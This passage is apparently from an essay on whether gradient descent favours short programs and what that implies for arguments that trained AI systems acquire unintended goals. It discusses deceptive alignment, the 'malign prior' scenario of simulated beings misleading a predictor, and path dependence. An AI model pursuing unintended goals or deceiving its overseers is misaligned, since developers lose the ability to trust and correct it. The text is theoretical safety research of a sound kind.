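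Memorising the training pairs would take about 26,000 bits, since each of roughly 3,800 answers needs 6.8 bits. A program for addition modulo 113 is far shorter, and it also works for unseen pairs. Both solutions fitted the training data, so something other than the data must have favoured the shorter one. In this experiment, part of the explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the researchers added to training.

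Furman also cites less direct evidence. An image classifier builds its detector for dog heads out of detectors for eyes, snouts and fur, much as a program calls subroutines. A network that can memorise random labels still learns a general rule when the labels are real. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations of the same data. One would expect all of this if training searched for short programs.

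Furman says explicitly that this is a hypothesis and that the evidence does not establish a consistent preference for simplicity. Two problems make the hypothesis hard to make precise. Programs are discrete, while a network's weights vary continuously, so it is unclear where one program ends and another begins. It is also unclear how gradient descent could find good programs quickly when every known approximation to Solomonoff induction takes exponential time. Furman looks for an answer in how weights determine functions, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. So far that theory has mostly described Bayesian learning, so the question about gradient descent remains open.

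### Hubinger and Belrose

In a 2023 exchange between people who worry about deceptive systems and their critics, both sides denied that networks closely resemble Solomonoff induction.

The exchange took place in the comments on Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose, who studies the inner workings of networks at EleutherAI, wrote that networks prefer simple functions and that this was, if anything, good for safety. Hubinger disagreed, writing that "essentially all of my hope for neural net inductive biases" comes from their differing from a true simplicity prior. Belrose replied that networks prefer a different kind of simplicity: "I would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity."

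Belrose used "simple" to mean roughly "low-frequency". The output of a low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes. A function can have a short description and still be far from low-frequency. For example, a few lines of code can compute the parity of all the input bits, but parity has the highest possible frequency because changing any one bit reverses the answer. A preference for low-frequency functions could therefore make networks generalise sensibly without favouring goals that have short descriptions.

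Hubinger fears a true simplicity prior partly because of the shortest-goal argument and partly because of a more speculative argument that the universal prior is "malign". Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. Those beings could make their program's output match our data until an important prediction came up, and then mislead us. Carlsmith gives this kind of argument little weight for trained networks, because it assumes an unlimited search over programs that ignores their running time. The error bound for Solomonoff induction also limits how often such programs could mislead the ideal predictor, although a few well-timed errors might still do harm.

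In a later discussion between the two, Belrose argued that theories about programs of varying length do not apply to deep learning, which adjusts the weights of a circuit whose size and running time are fixed. Hubinger replied that such theories can be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size. He agreed that description length is a very poor guide to some aspects of how networks generalise, but thought that it captures others. He also insisted that any count of possible goals must rest on a definite theory that at least predicts that networks generalise instead of memorising. Belrose similarly objects that the counting argument treats goals as if training drew them at random from a list, which nothing known about networks supports.

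## Whether hardness of learning defeats the argument about goals

Hubinger and Belrose disagreed about which solutions networks prefer. Hardness of learning raises a separate problem, since even a strong preference for short programs is no help if training has no feasible way of finding them. Applied to goals, the objection runs as follows:

1. If one-way functions exist, there are short, fast programs that no efficient learner can find from examples, although a modest number of examples would be enough to single them out.
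2. Training a network of feasible size for a feasible number of steps is an efficient learner.
3. So in some cases training cannot find the shortest program that fits its data.
4. The fact that a goal has the shortest description among those that fit the data therefore does not establish that training will produce it.

The inference is valid. Its first premise depends on an unproven assumption, but for ordinary gradient descent, the difficulty of learning parities supports the same conclusion without that assumption. How much of the shortest-goal argument still holds depends on whether goals have anything in common with ciphers or parities.

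### What local search can find

The researchers who come closest to making this objection were discussing learning in general, not goals. Step 4 is a reconstruction that combines their remarks with Hubinger's argument.

*Deep learning as program synthesis* presents deep learning as a feasible search for simple programs. When a reader brought up sparse parities in the comments, Furman agreed that, at least in theory, there is a substantial gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Furman gave pseudorandom functions as a favourite example, since a Bayesian learner would find them quickly and SGD could not. Furman did not withdraw the hypothesis about program search. The two positions are compatible if local search can reach most of the programs behind real-world data.

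Parities play a larger part in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob. (Hänni and Vaintrob are the Kaarel and Dmitry of the August 2026 result on Bayesian learning.) The discussion began with slides in which Bushnaq suggested that fitting a large network by local search is roughly a version of Solomonoff induction that takes less compute, because simple functions fill more of the space of weights. Vaintrob replied that "Findability/SGD is a massive part of what is actually learnable". On this view, training favors efficient solutions only among small changes to what the network already computes. Every solution that training finds needs a "learning story", a chain of such changes leading to it from a typical starting point. Vaintrob added that the solution an exact Bayesian learner would choose is not learnable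 in any interesting real-world setting.

Bushnaq answered "I agree with this" and called the slides a simplified first approximation. This concession is significant because the volume of weights that a function fills is the main reason to expect networks to resemble Solomonoff induction. But Bushnaq conceded only that volume is not the whole explanation.

Vaintrob explains this position more fully in the essay *The subset parity learning problem*. An algorithm is learnable only if it is built from simpler pieces that each reduce the error and that training can find without extraordinary luck. Parities have no such pieces. Vaintrob infers that if language models face problems of this kind, they probably solve them by way of easier tasks and end up with general solutions, "just not of the most efficient type".

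Vaintrob states the impossibility theorem for SGD with any batch size. That is too strong, because Abbe and Sandon's specially built network learns parities from single examples, but ordinary networks do have the difficulty Vaintrob describes. In a footnote, Vaintrob limits the conclusion further, saying it is not obvious that modern training involves anything like a large parity. Vaintrob also considers it reasonable to make little distinction between SGD and Bayesian learning within a small region of weight space or for simple circuits. Vaintrob mentions the usual counterargument that SGD does reach the Bayesian answer on real-life problems, but dismisses the papers behind it as faulty without discussing them in detail.

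Hänni makes a similar point about concepts. The idea of a wheel is simple, and people can invent one by thinking, but evolution struggles to because it searches locally. Hänni thinks SGD probably could not invent most mathematical concepts either, at any scale that fits in the universe, even though they are useful for prediction. People find these concepts by working out what a concept would have to do, which is more like solving a system of constraints than improving a rough version step by step. Hänni allows that a system produced by SGD might invent concepts by thinking about which ones to make.

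Bushnaq's reply concerned longer periods. Someone who doesn't know how to design a car can, instead of trying random designs, first solve an imaginary version of the problem in which the wheels turn without an engine, then return to the real one from a better starting point. Each step is local, but the whole search covers designs that a direct local search would miss. If Bushnaq is right, the set of programs a system can reach grows as it learns which problems to attempt first.

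Hänni's point suggests a more natural obstacle to learning the shortest goal than cryptography. That goal might depend on a concept that local search would never discover, in which case having a short description wouldn't help training find it. This is less of a problem for a system trained on human text, which already contains concepts that people took centuries to invent. A system that has read about hydrogen could learn the goal "maximise hydrogen". It would be unable to learn goals that depend on concepts nobody has written about, and the shortest goal on a universal machine could easily be one of these.

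Training may also fail to produce a single short program. Hänni described work on networks that learn group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. It seemed plausible that such a network adds up the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance, until the signal outweighs the noise. Hänni compared this to the vote in Solomonoff induction. If goals form the same way, a trained system's goals would be closer to the patchwork of motivations that Mallen and Shlegeris describe than to one goal with a definite length.

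### Seeds and passwords

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, has suggested that failing to find a key may not count against a learner with a simplicity prior. Kosoy had believed that pseudorandom generators ruled out a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior as a standard for efficient learners, because Bayesian prediction with that prior would have to distinguish a generator's output from random bits. Kosoy changed this view because of a comparison with a game in which an agent earns nothing until it enters a secret password.

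If a password consists of k random bits, an agent may need up to 2^k attempts, however intelligent it is. A reasonable theory of learning gives a guarantee that becomes exponentially weaker as the password gets longer, rather than treating the difficulty as a defect of the agent. A generator's seed is just as structureless as a password. Kosoy therefore conjectured that an efficient algorithm might achieve a good guarantee for a bounded simplicity prior, provided that the guarantee is allowed to weaken exponentially with the number of structureless bits and only modestly with everything else.

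A time-bounded form of sophistication, which is roughly the length of the part of a description that captures structure, would measure everything else. For a cipher whose program has 5,000 bits, the extra penalty would be about a million with a 20-bit key, which a learner can tolerate. With a 128-bit key it would be about 10^38, so the guarantee would be vacuous and the learner's failure on the cipher would not violate it. According to Kosoy, a generator that starts from a fresh random seed each time is not a counterexample either, because the relevant measure there is the difficulty of predicting its output from earlier output, which is already enormous. Epiplexity gives a similar result because it assigns almost no structure to pseudorandom data.

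The comparison has a weakness, because the agent in the game has no information about the password until it guesses correctly, whereas about 150 labels determine the cipher's key and the learner only lacks the computing time to use them. Lack of structure alone also doesn't make a rule hard to find. A randomly chosen parity subset has as little structure as a key, but Gaussian elimination recovers it quickly. A guarantee whose bound grew exponentially with the number of structureless bits would therefore allow failures that a good algorithm avoids.

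Kosoy also offered this only as a bold conjecture. Nobody has settled on a definition of time-bounded sophistication. The evidence that pseudorandomness is the only obstacle comes from the equivalence between one-way functions and the hardness of K^t on typical strings, and Kosoy considers this much weaker evidence than a worst-case result would be. Manifund's *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta* proposes looking for a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity, partly so that researchers can draw more precise conclusions about AI systems' goals. One of its criticisms is that Kolmogorov complexity does not order individual hypotheses properly, which matters for any argument that compares two particular goals.

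If structureless keys were the only obstacle, the cryptographic objection would apply only to goals that contain such a key, and the goals in this debate do not seem to. "Collect gold coins", "maximise hydrogen" and "do what this person wants" all refer to things the system has to know about in any case. A system that values silver coins will also earn some of the rewards meant for one that values gold coins, and training can start from there, whereas a cipher with one wrong bit in its key predicts no better than a coin flip. So a goal resembles a short password only superficially, even if it is pictured, as Carlsmith does, as the number of an entry in a database.

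One can invent a goal that depends on a real cryptographic key, such as "press the button that the cipher selects under key K". Someone who knew the key could write this goal into a network by hand, but training on rewards alone could not produce it. The theorems apply to goals of this kind.

### Two cases

The theorems concern data that determine the right answer, but in the shortest-goal argument the data don't determine the goal.

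An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. On each trial, the agent sees an input, and a cipher with a secret 128-bit key uses that input to determine which button earns a reward. As in the earlier example, suppose that the cipher and its key take 148 bits to describe. Solomonoff induction predicts almost every reward correctly after about 150 trials. A trained network can't distinguish the rewards from noise, and its choices on new inputs stay at chance after any feasible amount of training.

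Suppose the network trains many times over on a record of 10,000 trials and is large enough to memorise them. Training then produces a table of the right answers, which fits the data perfectly but takes about 10,000 bits. That is nearly 70 times the length of the keyed rule, the shortest program that fits, and the universal prior gives the keyed rule 2^9,852 times as much weight as the table.

Limiting the running time of programs would not bring the ideal closer to the network, because the cipher with its key built in runs fast. In *From SLT to AIT*, the 2025 post with the error bound for networks, Bushnaq says that some problems probably have no efficient predictor, and does not know why so many real-world problems have one. The buttons do have an efficient predictor, but it is hard to find.

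**Two goals that agree.** The second agent was trained on varied tasks, and either of two goals would have led to the behaviour that earned the most reward on all of them. They would lead to different behaviour only in situations that never came up in training. One goal takes 400 bits to describe and the other 450, using Hubinger's measure of simplicity, which Carlsmith describes as the length of the code for the algorithm.

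Both goals gave the data the same probability, so Bayesian updating doesn't change the ratio between their weights. The universal prior favours the shorter goal by 2^50 (about 10^15) to 1, and the ratio would be the same after training, even with a million more tasks of the same kind.

The hardness theorems do not help determine which goal training will produce. Their proofs turn a successful learner into a test that detects pseudorandom labels. In the argument about goals, no labels are pseudorandom, and training succeeds at predicting what earns reward whichever goal it produces. It might always produce the shorter goal, always the longer one, or each half the time. The theorems are consistent with all three outcomes, because none of them would help anyone break a cipher.

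This situation is realistic. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) discuss how two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing cannot give sufficient assurance that a widely deployed system is safe.

Cryptographic hardness also cannot easily make one of two such goals unlearnable while leaving the other learnable. If labels are pseudorandom, no hypothesis that an efficient learner could output, long or short, predicts them much better than chance. So if training has found a goal that predicts the rewards on fresh tasks, the rewards were not pseudorandom.

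There is an exception when a goal has a short description only because a pseudorandom generator can produce it from a short seed. Imagine that a system's goal includes a list of 1,000 kinds of object, each marked as valued or not, with no visible pattern. Training can teach the list item by item, which takes about 1,000 bits. If a generator with a 128-bit seed produced the list, there is also a much shorter goal that agrees with the list on all 1,000 items and differs on the next one. Training cannot find that shorter goal, and would produce the list. Nobody has suggested that the intended goals of AI systems, or the likely unintended ones, have a structure like this.

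### A strong claim and a weak claim

The premise that training favours short descriptions can mean two things. The strong claim is that training finds the shortest program that fits the data. The weak claim is that, among the goals training can reach, it is more likely to produce those with shorter descriptions.

If one-way functions exist, the strong claim is false, because the agent with the buttons learns a table instead of the keyed rule. Parities are a second counterexample for ordinary gradient descent, and they don't require the cryptographic assumption. Neither result affects the weak claim, which covers only what training can reach.

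A comment on the forum thread *we will select for "explicit search processes with simple objectives"* comes very close to the weak claim. The commenter divides the space of possible models into parts, one for each behaviour, and proposes that selection tends to land in the larger parts, which belong to behaviours with shorter descriptions. The resulting behaviour is then relatively simple among those the same process could have selected. The commenter thinks this holds at every step of gradient descent.

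A commenter in the thread objected that this needs further assumptions about the models. If a model is just one large square matrix of weights, for example, it generally has no shorter description, and the link between large parts and simple behaviours no longer holds. The objection is sound, because the weak claim depends on a network's design, as Teney's experiments with activation functions also suggest.

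The weak claim also needs a definition of "reachable" that does not depend on the result. If a goal counts as reachable only when training produces it, the claim is nearly empty. One workable definition is to train the same network many times on the same tasks for the same number of steps, varying the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and to call a goal reachable if it appears in more than some small fraction of runs. The claim is then that longer reachable goals tend to appear in fewer runs.

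This version quantifies the preference and can be tested, at least in principle. Suppose 100 runs produced the 400-bit goal 60 times and the 450-bit goal 40 times. Odds of 1.5 to 1 over a difference of 50 bits amount to a preference of about 0.8 percent per bit, compared with 100 percent per bit for the universal prior. Either result would support the weak claim, but only a preference close to the universal prior's would support the confident conclusion that training will produce an unintended goal because it is slightly shorter.

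Some recent theory suggests that gradient descent shares part of the Bayesian preference. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the later stages of SGD as a fluid seeping through porous rock, where the pores are regions of low error. The local learning coefficient λ describes how much volume such a region has. The volume of weights with error below ε is proportional to ε^λ, so if ε shrinks tenfold, a region with λ = 2 keeps a hundredth of its volume, while one with λ = 5 keeps only a hundred-thousandth. A second quantity measures how much of that volume SGD visits.

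Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD settles into roughly the Bayesian distribution over weights, with probabilities adjusted for how accessible each area is. This is close to the weak claim, with the qualification about reachability built in. But the result is local: it assumes large batches and weights already near a flat part of the error surface, and it describes the distribution inside one region, not which region a run enters. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they add in a parenthesis that the distribution might not exist.

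*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a case closer to that of the two goals. When a network fits its data perfectly, the average gradient vanishes and only noise moves the weights, which wander along the set of perfect fits. The paper shows that a simple model of noisy gradient descent drifts towards the more singular parts of this set, where the weights can vary more freely without increasing the error, and that this drift grows without limit close to those parts. Bayesian learning favours the same parts.

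Furman gives a third reason in another comment. Near such places the gradient is close to zero in many directions, so SGD has difficulty leaving them. Bayesian learning also favours them, but because of the volume they occupy.

All three results are about how much freedom the weights have. Applying them to short programs requires the further assumption that functions with short programs leave more weights free. Bushnaq thinks this assumption is false for networks in general, while the August 2026 result supports it for small circuits under particular conditions. The drift also takes place along connected sets of solutions, so if the 400-bit and 450-bit goals belong to separate sets, these results do not establish how often training would arrive at each.

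### The order of learning

The order in which a network learns is a more serious threat to the weak claim. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up from a 2023 research programme, argues that SGD is greedy: at each stage it learns whatever reduces the error most easily, then builds on that. The network may therefore end up with a combination of shallow methods even where a simpler algorithm would solve the whole task, if the simpler algorithm brings no benefit until it is complete.

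A learner that guesses instead of following gradients can find a solution made of two 10-bit pieces in at most 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 guesses, if each piece reduces the error by itself. A 15-bit solution whose bits must all be right at once takes up to 32,768 guesses, so a greedy search will usually find the 20-bit solution first. Leap complexity measures this effect for SGD, where a network learns a staircase far sooner than a single product with a slightly shorter description.

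The same calculation applies to the two goals. Suppose that the 450-bit goal consists of 45 pieces of 10 bits, each of which raises the reward when found. Finding them all takes at most 46,080 guesses. If the 400-bit goal brings no reward until all of it is in place, finding it takes up to 2^400 guesses. Training would then produce the longer goal practically every time, even though the shorter one is 10^15 times more probable under the universal prior. This happens without any cryptography. Excluding unreachable goals would not remove milder versions of the effect. If the shorter goal came in a few large pieces, training could reach it but would still produce it less often than the longer one.

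If the shorter goal also comes in pieces of 10 bits, the search takes at most 40,960 guesses, about 11 percent fewer than for the longer one. Training then tends to reach the shorter goal slightly sooner, which supports the weak claim, but the advantage is tiny compared with 10^15 to 1. The work of learning a goal in pieces grows in proportion to the goal's length, whereas the goal's weight under the universal prior halves with every bit. Gradient descent does not literally guess, so the exact figures mean little, but this difference does not depend on them.

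Greedy learning may also produce both solutions. The 2023 write-up describes a network that classified images in which a handwritten digit and a background pattern always had the same label, so either one was enough to classify the image. The two tasks were about equally complex, and the network learned both at similar rates.

The proposed explanation is that neither method was perfect. Suppose each method is certain of the answer for 90 percent of images and guesses on the rest, and that the two fail independently. Both fail on only 1 percent of images, so adding the second method to the first reduces the average loss about tenfold. A system that has learned a rough version of the intended goal could also acquire an unintended one for the same reason, as long as pursuing each goal earns some reward that pursuing the other misses.

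This reason does not apply when either goal would earn every reward by itself. Once a network follows one of them perfectly, the error no longer pushes it towards the other. The network tends to keep whichever goal it learns first, so a goal that is quick to learn has an advantage over one that is merely short. Noise and weight decay can still move the network afterwards, as happened with the memorised table in the experiment on addition modulo 113, but replacing the table took far longer than learning it.

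Researchers call this kind of sensitivity path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, and concludes that where path dependence is high, a proper theory of what training favours has to consider the order in which features appear. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses the likelihood of deception separately for high and low path dependence. Reinforcement learning probably increases path dependence compared with ordinary prediction, because a system's early behaviour affects which situations it meets later. An agent that starts out chasing coins, for example, will collect more experience of chasing coins, while a model that learns to predict a fixed body of text has no influence on its data.

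The experimental evidence is mixed. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, reported on modular addition, recognising digits, and classifying snapshots of a model of magnetism. Networks can learn these simple tasks either steadily or through a sudden improvement long after they have fitted the training data. Both routes led to the same features, stored in different ways, which counts against strong path dependence in what networks compute. The 2023 write-up reports that circuits often formed two or three at a time in a network that learned modular addition, whereas a purely greedy search should usually find them one at a time.

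The order of learning might explain a preference for simplicity. Furman speculates that simpler programs lie along the paths to more complex ones, so a network that improves in small steps passes through the simple programs first. If one of them already fits the data, training stops there. Staircases behave this way because each stage is a simpler rule than the next, but parities do not, and it is unknown whether goals are more like staircases or parities. Goals mostly refer to concepts a system has learned for other reasons, which suggests that many goals are easy to learn from what the system already knows.

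Learning order is therefore a more serious problem for the shortest-goal argument than cryptography is. Cryptographic hardness rules out only goals that depend on a hidden key, which nobody expects to matter, and when it rules out such a goal, it also rules out every accurate imitation of it. Learning order affects ordinary goals, including pairs that the training data cannot separate, and it can reverse the preference for the shorter one. The result also depends on the particular training process, since presenting the tasks in a different order may change which of two goals a network learns even though their lengths stay the same. Order never affects the result for an exact Bayesian learner with independent examples.

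This gives little reassurance about unintended goals. Hubinger's other argument for deception depends on the path training takes, not on description length, so evidence of strong path dependence would shift the concern to that argument rather than remove it. Developers could also make use of path dependence. If early training determines which of several equally successful goals a model learns, changing the first stages could have a large effect on the result, as *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out, and developers can change those stages much more easily than the length of a goal's description.
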